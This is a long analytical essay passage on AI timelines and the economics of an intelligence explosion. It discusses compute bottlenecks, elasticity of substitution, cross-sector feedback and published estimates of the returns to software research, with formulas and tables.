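Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that people should spread their forecasts over a wide range of dates instead of holding short or long timelines. Informed experts disagree so much, in Ord's view, that anyone with a narrow forecast must assume they see things more clearly than most of those experts. Transformative AI here means roughly AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that doubles the pace of science and technology. Ord's median date for it is 2038, with an 80 per cent interval from 3 to 100 years away.

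Many forecasters are less certain than their reputations suggest. Ord gives the example of a forecast by Kokotajlo for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely year was 2028, but the chance of arrival by then was only 27 per cent. The median was 2030, and the 80 per cent interval ended after 2050. The probability averaged about 10 percentage points a year over the current US presidential term, 9 over the next and 3 over the one after. Kokotajlo has since moved the forecast earlier and, according to Patel, expects superintelligence in 2027.

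Ord's argument is a good reason to keep a long tail, but some of the disagreement it relies on is out of date. Ord cites surveys from 2022 and 2023, and forecasts have mostly moved earlier since then. Over five years, the average time until AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus fell from about 50 years to about five. Older forecasts should count for less after a shift that large, though Erdil's median of 2040 shows that forecasters still disagree.

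Ord and 80,000 Hours differ mainly in how much probability they put on the early peak, which matters for planning. Ord gives a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI within five years, so a project that takes five years to produce results, such as a book, keeps about 80 per cent of its expected value. On the rough numbers from 80,000 Hours, it would keep about half.

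## Compute shortages and wider economic feedback

Erdil doubted that AI research could speed up on its own, because it needs experiments as well as thinking, and experiments use scarce computing power. A high value of r doesn't remove this problem, because the simple model that puts the threshold at r = 1 treats labour as the only input to research.

### How far labour can replace computing power

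Economists describe this kind of trade-off with a constant-elasticity production function. For AI research, with equal weights on the two inputs, it is

R = [½C^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here R is research effort, C is the computing power available for experiments, and L is research labour. The parameter ρ determines the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which measures how easily one input can replace the other.

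If C and L both start at 1, R also starts at 1. Labour (L) then grows while C stays fixed. If ρ is negative (σ below 1), L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows. The bracket never falls below ½, so R never rises above (½)^(1/ρ). Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson, illustrates this with ρ = −0.2. The ceiling is then 2⁵ = 32, or roughly 30 times today's pace, no matter how many AI researchers there are or how clever they become. If σ is above 1, L^ρ grows without limit and R has no ceiling.

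| σ (and ρ) | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | A million times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 (−0.4) | 2.4 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 (−0.2) | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 (0) | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | 1,000 | No limit |
| 2 (0.5) | 4.3 | 30 | 266 | 250,000 | No limit |

Davidson treats R as the pace of progress. If extra effort partly duplicates earlier work, the ceiling on that pace is lower. With λ = 0.5, for example, a 32-fold rise in effort speeds up progress less than sixfold. Once research effort stops growing, progress slows from that ceiling because ideas keep getting harder to find, just as it would with a fixed team of people.

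Forecasts of the next few years barely depend on whether σ is exactly 1 or slightly below it, even though σ = 1 looks like another knife-edge. The ceiling is 2^(σ/(1−σ)) times the starting effort. At σ = 0.95 that is about 500,000 times, which is too high to matter over that period.

### A threshold that moves

Under partial automation, the feedback exponent was p = 1 + aλ − β, where a is the percentage gain in research effort from one per cent more AI labour. Acceleration then required r to exceed 1/a. The same condition applies here, but a changes as labour piles up:

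a = L^ρ / (C^ρ + L^ρ)

With ρ = −0.2, a starts at one half, so r has to exceed 2 at first. This threshold rises to 3.5 after labour has grown a hundredfold, 5 after a thousandfold, and about 17 after a millionfold. Even research with a very high r would therefore accelerate for a while and then slow down. With σ = 2, the threshold instead falls from 2 to 1.1 after a hundredfold increase in labour.

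Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive the long-run conditions for an explosion. If σ is above 1, the usual condition r > 1 is enough. If σ is 1, r has to exceed 1 divided by labour's weight, a threshold of 2 when the weights are equal. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires β to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as research advances. A fixed team of human researchers could then produce an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

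### Two opposite estimates from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu also tried to measure σ from how companies respond to prices, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Suppose the price of computing power halves while researchers' pay stays the same. A company that wants the cheapest mix of inputs will use more computing power per researcher, and σ determines how much more. Computing power per researcher doubles if σ is 1, leaving the split of spending unchanged, and more than doubles if σ is above 1.

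Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers, and companies shifted their spending towards it. Whitfill and Wu estimate the elasticity of substitution between the two, σ, at 2.58 (standard error 0.34) from 27 yearly observations. At that value, halving the price of computing power would raise its use per researcher about sixfold, and a shortage of computing power would not cap a software intelligence explosion.

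They then replaced raw computing power with the number of experiments a company could run near the size of its largest training runs. Those runs grew so fast that each such experiment became more expensive relative to a researcher's pay, even though each calculation became cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on experiments. Buyers behave this way when they can't easily do without the expensive input, so the estimate of σ falls to −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would be useless without extra experiments.

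Neither estimate is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute, a ratio that the news site The Information had reported for OpenAI in 2024. Under this assumption, the number of near-frontier experiments is the same for every company in every year. Experiments per researcher therefore vary only with headcount, and the headcount figures include staff who do no research. Whitfill and Wu warn that the near-zero estimate could be badly wrong for this reason.

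The high estimate is fragile too. It falls to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89, below the threshold, with a different way of calculating compute prices. Whitfill and Wu call the results of their checks qualitatively similar, but a σ of 0.89 implies a ceiling, though a high one at around 300 times the starting effort. They give one reason to doubt the raw-compute version: if it were correct, adding the size of training runs to the regression shouldn't have changed the answer.

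No better estimate seems to have replaced these. In September 2026, Chan and colleagues still relied on them and called the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed.

### Borrowing σ from the rest of the economy

Before these estimates existed, Epoch AI relied on evidence from other industries. It cited an estimate by the economists Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval that the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in US manufacturing is 0.7, and concluded that a software-only explosion would end after less than a tenfold gain in efficiency. With equal weights, a σ of 0.7 puts the ceiling at about five times the starting pace. Davidson reports that estimates for the wider economy imply ceilings of roughly 2 to 100 times that pace.

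Davidson's Forethought note gives several reasons not to apply these values to AI research. The ratio of labour to capital in the data typically varies by a factor of about two, whereas an explosion would change it by many powers of ten. Most estimates also cover short periods, and longer-run ones tend to be closer to 1. The economist Charles Jones suggested in 2003 that firms can't use a sudden influx of workers well at first, but eventually invent methods that suit the new mix of labour and capital. Automated researchers might make that adjustment in days or weeks.

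These points justify wide uncertainty about σ, but they don't show that it is high. Davidson's argument that automated researchers would be smarter and faster as well as more numerous is also incomplete. In a survey for another project, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that raising every employee to the level of the best one would speed up AI progress sixfold. But if smarter researchers only count as more labour, they reach the ceiling set by compute sooner without raising it. The argument works only if their better judgement lets them make more progress with each experiment.

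Davidson also thinks the implied ceilings are too low. A maximum speed-up below 10 seems implausible to Davidson, and one below 30 somewhat implausible, because unlimited labour could optimise every part of the software, design much better experiments and stop unpromising ones early. Manufacturing offers fewer such opportunities, since a washing-machine factory can't learn much from making miniature washing machines. A sceptic can reasonably reply that this is an intuition about the quantity in dispute, and Davidson accepts that someone could defend a low ceiling.

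Davidson's best guess is that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0, and that a shortage of compute would therefore limit research only after labour had grown by several powers of ten. The table above suggests that the shortage would matter sooner. With a thousand times the labour, research effort rises 32-fold at ρ = 0 but only 10-fold at ρ = −0.2. Davidson puts the chance of an explosion at 10 to 40 per cent, defining it as a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute within a year on existing hardware.

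### Whether experiments get cheaper

The most important objection is that research needs experiments, and compute is only a means of running them. If better algorithms halve the compute an experiment needs, the same chips can run twice as many experiments. Software progress then increases both inputs to research.

A small extension of the model shows how much depends on this. Suppose that each one per cent improvement in software lets a company run ε per cent more useful experiments on the same chips. It also increases AI labour by one per cent. When σ is below 1, the slower-growing input eventually limits research effort, so effort grows ε per cent for each one per cent of software progress. The feedback exponent becomes

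p = 1 + ελ − β

and acceleration requires r to exceed 1/ε. If experiments get cheaper as fast as software improves, ε is 1 and the threshold returns to r = 1, whatever the value of σ. If they get cheaper half as fast, r has to exceed 2. If they don't get cheaper at all, no value of r is enough.

Sceptics have a good case for a low ε. Whitfill and Wu point out that better algorithms make a company's research and its largest training runs more efficient together, so the number of experiments it can run at a fixed fraction of the size of those runs doesn't change. If researchers learn mainly from experiments of that relative size, better algorithms don't relieve the compute shortage.

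Davidson answers that the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen over the past ten years, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the total supply of AI chips, yet algorithms kept improving. This is evidence against near-frontier experiments being strictly necessary, but the progress came while computing power was growing rapidly. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says that much of the measured gain in efficiency might come from a handful of innovations that work better at larger scales. One example Chan and colleagues give is the transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, which brings large gains when training compute is high and relatively small ones when it is low. With a fixed stock of chips, companies might find fewer such gains, in which case r would be lower than the historical record suggests.

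*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests more directly how much good judgement can get out of a fixed amount of compute. It gives AI models eight open-ended research tasks. The tested model only designs experiments and interprets the results, while the same AI coder runs every experiment on a single Nvidia H100 chip, with a limit of 40 hours of chip time. A model that matches the best human expert's result in half the chip time gets a compute multiplier of 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before.

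This rapid rise supports Davidson's view that judgement can save compute. But the newer models differ in many ways, including the resources their developers spent on training them, so the trend doesn't show what extra thinking alone would achieve. Jaffe and Sherburn came closer to testing this when they made Claude Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments instead of waiting for results. Its multiplier rose by a factor of 1.38 and total cost rose by 53 per cent, but the interval for the factor ran from 0.86 to 2.18, which includes no gain.

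A researcher who can predict an experiment's result doesn't need to run it. In another test, models predicted the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and the results of earlier experiments. The best models closed about half the gap between the error of a naive guess and the unavoidable error caused by random variation between runs. If the trend continued, models would close 90 per cent of the gap by October 2030.

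The tasks also favour AI because they give quick, clear feedback and need only one chip, whereas frontier companies run much larger experiments. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the multipliers roughly halved, although with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. None of the 540 AI solutions they classified contained a newly invented component. A compute multiplier also measures how quickly a model reaches a given result, not how far unlimited thinking could go on the same chips. The models' final results relative to the experts' improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. AI could therefore use experiments very efficiently and still face a low ceiling on what it can achieve with the same chips.

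### Tasks that resist automation

Cunningham and colleagues list five inputs that could run short: compute for experiments, compute for training, compute for running AI systems, data, and human labour. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028, though AI companies already train on data that their models generate.

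If AI can do most research tasks but not all of them, human labour becomes the scarce input. The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones studied this problem for the whole economy. As Tadepalli explains, they emphasised that explosive growth requires full automation, because rapid progress on some tasks can't sustain overall growth while other essential tasks lag behind. Economists call this a Baumol effect, after William Baumol.

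Tadepalli applies their model to AI research and derives the ceiling. Suppose AI can do a share s of research tasks, has unlimited labour for them, and leaves a fixed number of people to concentrate on the rest. Research effort can then reach at most

(1 − s)^(−1/(1−σ))

times what the people would achieve alone, where σ is now the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Growth models usually put this σ between 0.5 and 0.67.

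| Share of tasks automated | Ceiling with σ = 0.5 | Ceiling with σ = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 8 |
| 90% | 100 | 1,000 |
| 99% | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

At 50 per cent automation, the ceiling is low enough to prevent anything like an explosion, but at 99 per cent it would probably not matter until very late. The ceiling also rises as AI takes over more tasks, so research can accelerate indefinitely without full automation if the remaining human share shrinks fast enough. Tadepalli therefore sets separate conditions for how fast AI becomes more efficient and how fast it takes over new tasks (see "Estimating returns to software research from past progress"). Chan and colleagues say there is no good data on which research tasks will resist automation or how much they would limit progress.

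### Research sectors that feed one another

Scarce inputs raise the value of r needed for an explosion, while feedback from outside software research lowers it. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of research sectors in which progress and automation in one sector make research in others more productive. Higher output also funds more research. In the model, growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic feedback loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, even if no single loop is.

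The condition concerns the dominant eigenvalue of a matrix that records how strongly progress in each sector feeds research in every other. For a simplified example, consider two sectors, software and chip design, with returns to research of 0.7 and 0.5 respectively. Suppose AI does all the research in both, and the amount of AI labour is chip performance multiplied by software efficiency. Suppose also that better designs reach all existing chips immediately, which is very unrealistic but keeps the arithmetic simple.

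If chips are fixed, each doubling of cumulative software research produces only 0.7 of a doubling in software efficiency, so progress slows. Chip research slows even faster if software is fixed, because each doubling produces only 0.5 of a doubling in chips. But if both improve, a doubling of cumulative research in each sector increases AI labour by 1.2 doublings, which is more than enough to sustain the next round.

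In matrix form, each row gives the effects on one sector of a doubling in software and a doubling in chips:

| | From software | From chips |
|---|---|---|
| To software | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| To chips | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If software and chips improve in the ratio 7 to 5, one round of feedback keeps that ratio and multiplies both improvements by 1.2. This multiplier is the dominant eigenvalue. Growth accelerates if the multiplier is above 1 and slows if it is below 1, assuming no outside input is growing.

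The result depends on how much AI contributes to chip research. If one per cent more AI labour raised research effort by only 0.2 per cent, both numbers in the bottom row would fall to 0.1 and the eigenvalue to 0.8. In this example, the two loops together pass the threshold only if the increase in effort exceeds 0.6 per cent.

### Output that pays for more chips

Money provides another loop. The earlier calculation with growing compute took its growth rate c as given, but better AI also earns revenue, which companies can spend on chips. Suppose that each one per cent improvement in software pays for e per cent more computing power, so that c = eg, where g is the growth rate of software efficiency. Putting this into the earlier equation gives

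(dg/dt)/g = [λ(1 + e) − β]g

Growth now accelerates if r is greater than 1/(1 + e). If e is 0.5, the threshold falls from 1 to about 0.67.

The money could also buy chips to relieve a shortage of compute for experiments. If σ is below 1 and better software doesn't reduce the compute that experiments need, the extra chips remove the fixed ceiling, and long-run acceleration requires r to exceed 1/e. With e at 0.5, r must exceed 2. This is a demanding threshold, but without the extra chips no value of r would be enough.

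The size of e depends mainly on the timescale. Over a few months it is close to zero for the world as a whole, although one company can outbid another for existing chips. Over several years e could be substantial, but the limits on chipmaking equipment described earlier would still slow the response.

### A singularity within six years

In a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues find that fully automating software research, together with 5 per cent automation in other sectors, produces a singularity (singular growth in their equations) within six years.

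An early singularity date may come from fairly weak feedback. If software efficiency initially doubles every four and a half months, the estimate that Chan and colleagues use, a p of only 1.09 in the one-variable growth equation brings a singularity within about six years. The growth rate would double in the first three years and reach six times its starting value after five. By the end of year three, software efficiency would have doubled about 11 times, compared with 8 times under steady exponential growth, so the first half of the period would look like a moderate acceleration.

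The forecast still needs strong assumptions. It starts from full automation of software research, so the six years don't include the time needed to get there. The calibrated trends come from a period when companies were rapidly adding chips and staff, and the feedback must stay as strong far beyond the range of that data. Slow-moving inputs could also hold it back. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't overturn the result if task automation advances fast enough, but this doesn't settle whether it will.

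If AI's contribution to chip research in the two-sector example were only 5 per cent, the software returns needed for acceleration would fall only from 1 to 0.975. A little automation elsewhere can therefore start acceleration when software returns are already near the threshold, but if they were well below 1, acceleration would require much larger effects from other sectors or from the economic loop.

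### The same r on both sides of the threshold

Published arguments about whether AI research is "above or below one" often rest on different assumptions about what stays fixed. The table applies several of the conditions above to two values of r. It assumes that AI does all the research and that ideas get harder to find. Where research also needs experiments, it assumes that better software doesn't reduce the resources each experiment takes.

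| Inputs to research | r needed | Long run, r = 0.8 | Long run, r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour only, chips fixed | 1 | Slows | Accelerates |
| Labour and experiments, σ = 1, equal weights, chips fixed | 2 | Slows | Slows |
| Labour and experiments, σ below 1, chips fixed | No value is enough | Slows | Slows |
| Labour only, revenue buys chips (e = 0.5) | 0.67 | Accelerates | Accelerates |
| Labour and experiments, σ below 1, revenue buys chips (e = 0.5) | 2 | Slows | Slows |

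Research with r = 0.8 could slow down over the next six months on existing chips and still accelerate over a decade as revenue is reinvested. Forecasters who disagree about whether it will accelerate may both be right if they are holding different inputs fixed, so the question can't be settled until they say which ones.

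## Estimating returns to software research from past progress

Whichever inputs a forecaster holds fixed, the result depends on r, and nearly every published value of r comes from the same calculation. In the standard research equation, steady growth in research input eventually makes software efficiency grow r times as fast, so anyone who can measure the two growth rates only has to divide one by the other:

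r = (growth rate of software efficiency) / (growth rate of research input)

This is convenient, because the data can rarely separate λ from β. But it leaves β, and therefore the sharpness of any speed-up, unknown.

### One estimate from raw numbers

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Anson Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates from models dating from 2012 to 2023 that the computation needed to train a model to a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, which is about 1.4 doublings of efficiency a year. OpenAI's staff, used here as the measure of research input, has grown about 2.3-fold a year since late 2022, or 1.2 doublings. Dividing 1.4 by 1.2 gives an r of about 1.2, slightly above the threshold.

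The estimate of r depends on the dates used. OpenAI's staff grew roughly tenfold in the four years to March 2025, or only 0.83 doublings a year, which gives an r of 1.7. Neither period matches the efficiency data, most of which comes from before 2022.

Dividing growth rates also assumes that both are steady. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, call this the naive method and recommend it only for rough estimates. They show that it can mislead when λ is small, because efficiency then responds slowly to a change in research effort. Suppose that the true r is 1.5, λ is 0.5, and research input has long grown at a continuously compounded 40 per cent a year, so that efficiency grows at 60 per cent. A hiring boom then raises input growth to 85 per cent. Efficiency growth doesn't rise immediately, so the measured ratio drops to 0.7 even though r hasn't changed. The ratio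 recovers to 1.0 after two years and 1.2 after four. AI companies have had a hiring boom since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so ratios from recent years may be too low.

### Chess engines and other software

The 2024 paper by Erdil and colleagues is now mainly of historical interest because it came out before the first reasoning models and before AI wrote much of AI companies' code. But later estimates use its methods, and its chess data are still the most detailed available.

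Stockfish is an open-source chess engine whose developers record how much each update improves its playing strength. Erdil and colleagues converted these gains into equivalent computing power, counting about 99 rating points as one doubling. They measured research input by the number of tests the project ran each day on proposed changes. From 255 observations between 2013 and 2024, they estimated an r of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. The threshold of 1 is just over one standard error higher, so the data don't rule out an r above 1. Epoch AI called this weak evidence against a runaway, if AI research is anything like research on chess engines.

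Because the input is tests, 0.83 measures the returns to running more experiments. An AI company with a fixed stock of chips could add AI researchers but not run many more experiments, so its returns to labour alone might be lower.

The paper covers four other kinds of software: computer vision, reinforcement learning, linear programming, and solvers for logical formulas. For each, the only measure of output was one average growth rate over several years, and input was measured by the number of people publishing in the field. Erdil and colleagues started from a broad range of possible values for r and updated it on that single data point. The median estimate of r was above 1 in all four cases, but the difference from 1 was never statistically significant.

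For comparison, Erdil and colleagues also estimated r for the whole US economy. From 1948 to 2014, productivity grew by 1.41 per cent a year and research input by 5.15 per cent, which gives an r of 0.27. Input and output rose together so closely that 67 years of data had about as much power to separate λ from β as three independent observations would. They couldn't reject the hypothesis that research input had no effect on productivity. This makes the US figure an unreliable benchmark, though it suggests that returns in software are unusually high.

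### Later estimates

Eth and Davidson (2025) divided rates of efficiency improvement in several fields by the growth of research input and got values of r from 1 to 4. Ho and Whitfill (2025) applied the single-data-point method to AI, using the number of published papers as the input.

| Source | Evidence | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
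| Eth and Davidson | Several fields of software | Not given | 1 to 4 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision, with adjustments | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Tadepalli | Language models and computer vision | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Most of these values are at or above 1, but they are not independent. Three rows rely at least partly on estimates of training efficiency in computer vision, and every estimate for language models depends on a few disputed measurements of algorithmic progress.

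The language-model range from Ho and Whitfill is the only one that lies wholly above 1, but their estimate falls slightly below 1 when research input is measured differently. In a second calculation, they used OpenAI's staff and computing power instead of papers. Staff grew by 0.85 a year (continuously compounded) and spending on compute by 1.3. Compute made up about two-thirds of research spending, so they gave it two-thirds of the weight, which makes total input grow by about 1.15 a year. With efficiency growing at 1.1, r is about 0.96 instead of 1.89.

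### Copies and abler researchers

All of these estimates treat research labour as one quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. The standard equation implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and splits AI progress into capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, which is how much research a unit of computing power produces on those tasks.

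In this model, the total supply of human and AI labour limits research effort, and this supply rises as AI becomes more efficient. Effort is also limited by the ceiling from the previous section, which comes from the tasks that only people can do and rises only when AI learns to do more of them. Effort can't exceed either limit, so even if AI can do 99 per cent of the tasks, effort at most doubles when AI supplies only as much labour as the human staff.

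A software intelligence explosion therefore requires each doubling of cumulative research to more than double both limits, AI labour and the human ceiling. Tadepalli calls the number of doublings of AI labour the efficiency returns, and the number of doublings of the human ceiling the capability returns. The efficiency returns are r, measured with the efficiency of running AI. Both returns must be above 1, so the lower one determines whether progress accelerates in the long run.

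The model doesn't fully avoid the Radford problem. Within a single task, it still treats higher quality as equivalent to lower cost, so an AI with far better judgement about research directions counts only as a more efficient one. Tadepalli considers this more acceptable for one task than for research as a whole.

### Putting numbers on the two conditions

For the growth of efficiency, Tadepalli averages four published rates.

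| What the estimate measures | Improvement per year | Continuously compounded rate | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute to run a model that reaches a fixed score on graduate-level science questions | 3.2-fold | 1.17 | 1/2 |
| Compute to train a language model to a fixed level | 2.7-fold | 0.99 | 1/6 |
| Compute to train an image classifier to a fixed level | 2.5-fold | 0.92 | 1/6 |
| Language-model training gains that don't depend on scale | 1.1-fold | 0.09 | 1/6 |

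The weighted average is 0.92. Staff at leading AI companies grew at about 0.86 a year, so the efficiency returns are 0.92/0.86 = 1.07. This is barely above the threshold, and it depends heavily on the last row. If Tadepalli had left that row out and kept the relative weights of the others, the result would have been 1.26.

Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli infers capability from the time horizons published by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half of the time. Since 2023 the horizon of the best models has doubled every 131 days, a growth rate of 1.93 a year, and Tadepalli attributes 46 per cent of this growth to software. Tadepalli then assumes a distribution of working hours across tasks of different lengths, under which each doubling of the horizon automates about 60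 per cent of the work that people still do. Together these figures give capability returns of 3.45.

The estimate of 3.45 depends on an assumption about task lengths. That assumption is based on only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours, the longest of which took 18.5 hours. Fitting the same curve to all tasks longer than one hour lowers the capability returns to about 1.4. The tasks are also tidier than real research, with a clear scope and automatic scoring. If long, untidy projects make up more of AI research than the fitted curve implies, or are hard to automate for reasons other than length, 3.45 is too high.

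### What the 49 per cent means

To see how the uncertainties combine, Tadepalli drew the inputs at random 200,000 times from ranges based on the published evidence.

| Result | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both returns above 1 (an explosion) | 49% |
| Only the capability returns above 1 | 37% |
| Only the efficiency returns above 1 | 7% |
| Neither above 1 | 7% |

Tadepalli chose the ranges to cover the existing estimates, not to represent anyone's considered beliefs about the inputs, so the result should not be read as a 49 per cent chance of an explosion. The choice of ranges matters a lot when the central estimate is so close to the threshold. Leaving out the scale-independent rate, for instance, would raise the share of draws with efficiency returns above 1 from 56 to roughly 70 per cent. The model also omits the compute needed for experiments, which could prevent an explosion even if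 both conditions held. It excludes the possibility that AI takes over the last human tasks or gains from superhuman judgement about what to research, either of which could make an explosion more likely.

The simulation is more useful for showing which measurements matter. Learning the true growth rate of efficiency would remove 45 per cent of the variance in whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24 per cent for learning all five other inputs together. An explosion occurs in none of the draws in the slowest fifth of efficiency growth and in 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth. Efficiency is also the lower of the two returns in 80 per cent of draws, so it is the likelier bottleneck, although that result partly depends on the weak evidence about task lengths.

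Uncertainty this wide is enough to give a forecast two peaks. In the earlier example with a ceiling of 15 doublings, a standard deviation of 0.2 in r produced two peaks, and Tadepalli's distribution for the efficiency returns is about twice as wide. With that distribution, the example has roughly 44 per cent of the probability at the ceiling and 28 per cent below six doublings, but only 12 per cent between eight doublings and the ceiling. A forecaster who accepted these numbers and assumed full automation and a sharp ceiling would have a bimodal forecast mainly because the data on r are so poor, and better measurements could remove one of the peaks.

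### What counts as research input

The next largest source of uncertainty is the growth of research input, which varies widely with the measure used. Tadepalli reports that research and engineering staff grew by about 23 per cent a year across the whole sector, but about 2.4-fold a year at the leading companies. Adding experimental compute, using Ho and Whitfill's weights, raises the growth of input to about 3.2-fold a year. The table shows the r that each measure implies for three rates of efficiency improvement.

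| Efficiency improvement per year | Sector-wide research staff | Staff at leading companies | Staff and experimental compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 3-fold | 5.3 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 10-fold | 11 | 2.7 | 2.0 |

Headcount at the leading companies probably grows faster than the true research input, which would make the estimate of r too low. Headcount includes people in sales and support, and companies that hire this quickly may have to accept less able or less experienced researchers. It also leaves out academic work that companies build on, such as the computer vision research that produced the residual connections used in many language models. Erdil and colleagues warn that a narrow measure of a new field often grows much faster than a broad one because it starts from a lower base.

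AI assistance has the opposite effect. If AI already does part of the research, total labour has grown faster than headcount. The ratio then includes the progress AI helped to make but not AI's labour, which biases r upwards. This bias was probably small until 2024 but must have grown since, and it will make headcount less and less useful as a measure.

Leaving out experimental compute also makes r look too high, because companies have bought chips even faster than they have hired people. With compute included, Tadepalli's efficiency rate of 0.92 gives an r of 0.8 instead of 1.07. If the stock of chips then stops growing, the threshold for r also rises, to 3 when σ = 1 and labour has a third of the weight. Ho and Whitfill make the same correction by dividing their estimates by three, which lowers 1.89 to 0.63 and 1.26 to 0.42. This is the strongest evidence against a software intelligence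 explosion if experiments are essential and better software doesn't reduce the compute they need. Both assumptions are disputed, as the previous section explained.

### How fast is software improving?

Efficiency growth matters most and is the hardest quantity to estimate. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Epoch AI collects estimates of how quickly the training compute needed for a given capability falls. Including margins of error, the estimates range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. The familiar figure of threefold comes from Ho and colleagues, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5-fold to 64-fold on updated data. Epoch AI's best guess is tenfold, with an 80 per cent interval from 2-fold to 50-fold.

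Raising the rate from threefold to tenfold roughly doubles r, from 1.3 to 2.7 with company staff as the input. One reason to use a higher rate is that the older estimates largely omit improvements made after pretraining, such as teaching a model to reason at length before it answers, so they put r too low. Epoch AI puts the gain from early reasoning models at about tenfold on some benchmarks.

However, a steady tenfold gain a year seems hard to reconcile with how little the models have changed. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 have fairly similar designs, but they came out almost six years apart, so the tenfold rate implies about a millionfold gain in efficiency between them. The 700-fold gain since GPT-2 mentioned earlier is only about 2.5-fold a year.

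Several of the methods could also exaggerate progress, which would make r look too high. Ho and colleagues assumed that every developer had equally good software at any given time. But the developers with the most compute may also have had the best methods, which makes it hard to separate the effects of compute and software. The economist Parker Whitfill argues that correcting for this could lower the estimated progress by about a factor of ten. Developers also train models to do well on popular benchmarks, and part of that improvement doesn't carry over to other work.

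### Better data or better algorithms

Much of what researchers call algorithmic progress may be progress in training data. Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that the usual term is misleading because it covers everything that compute can't explain. Patel and Han tested this in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They compared model designs from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, a recent open model, and datasets from a 2019 collection of web pages linked from Reddit to much larger and better-filtered ones from 2025. The newer data contributed more than the newer designs, but they call it naive to conclude that the work on models was much less important.

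How this affects r depends on where the better data came from. AI companies spend billions of dollars on data, much of it on outside suppliers whose workers don't appear in the companies' headcounts. If that spending has grown faster than staff, research input has grown faster than the estimates assume, and the estimated r is too high. If the gains come mainly from filtering and generating data, AI could do more of that work, and the measured returns might carry over to automated research.

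Distillation, which trains a small model on the output of a larger one, is a clearer source of error. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the capabilities of the language model BERT with about 3 per cent of the training compute, not counting the compute that went into BERT. Distillation reduces the compute needed for existing capabilities but doesn't on its own produce a more capable frontier model, so counting it as ordinary efficiency progress will make the estimate of r too high for frontier AI.

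### Gains that appear only at larger scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested how much of the progress from 2012 to 2023 came from improvements that work better at larger scales. They trained small language models with older and newer components and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same performance. At the smallest scale, all the changes together reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying their separate effects would have predicted a factor of 21.7, so combining the gains from individual innovations in this way can overstate progress.

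They then compared transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, at several sizes. The transformer's advantage widened as the models grew. Extrapolating to the scale of large training runs in 2023, they estimated that the switch to transformers cut the compute needed by a factor of 352, and that a better balance between model size and training data cut it by a further factor of 3.7. Improvements that work equally well at any scale contributed a factor of 2.6. The total is about 3,360-fold, compared with 22,000-fold in the study by Ho and colleagues. Measured in logarithms, 88 per cent of the total comes from the two improvements that depend on scale.

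Measured efficiency can rise without any new ideas. Gundlach and colleagues describe a developer that keeps the same modern design and trains larger models. Its efficiency improves by about 63 per cent a year when measured against LSTMs, but not at all when measured against ordinary transformers. Estimates that use an old baseline therefore count some of the benefits of compute as software progress, which overstates r for a period when the stock of chips is fixed.

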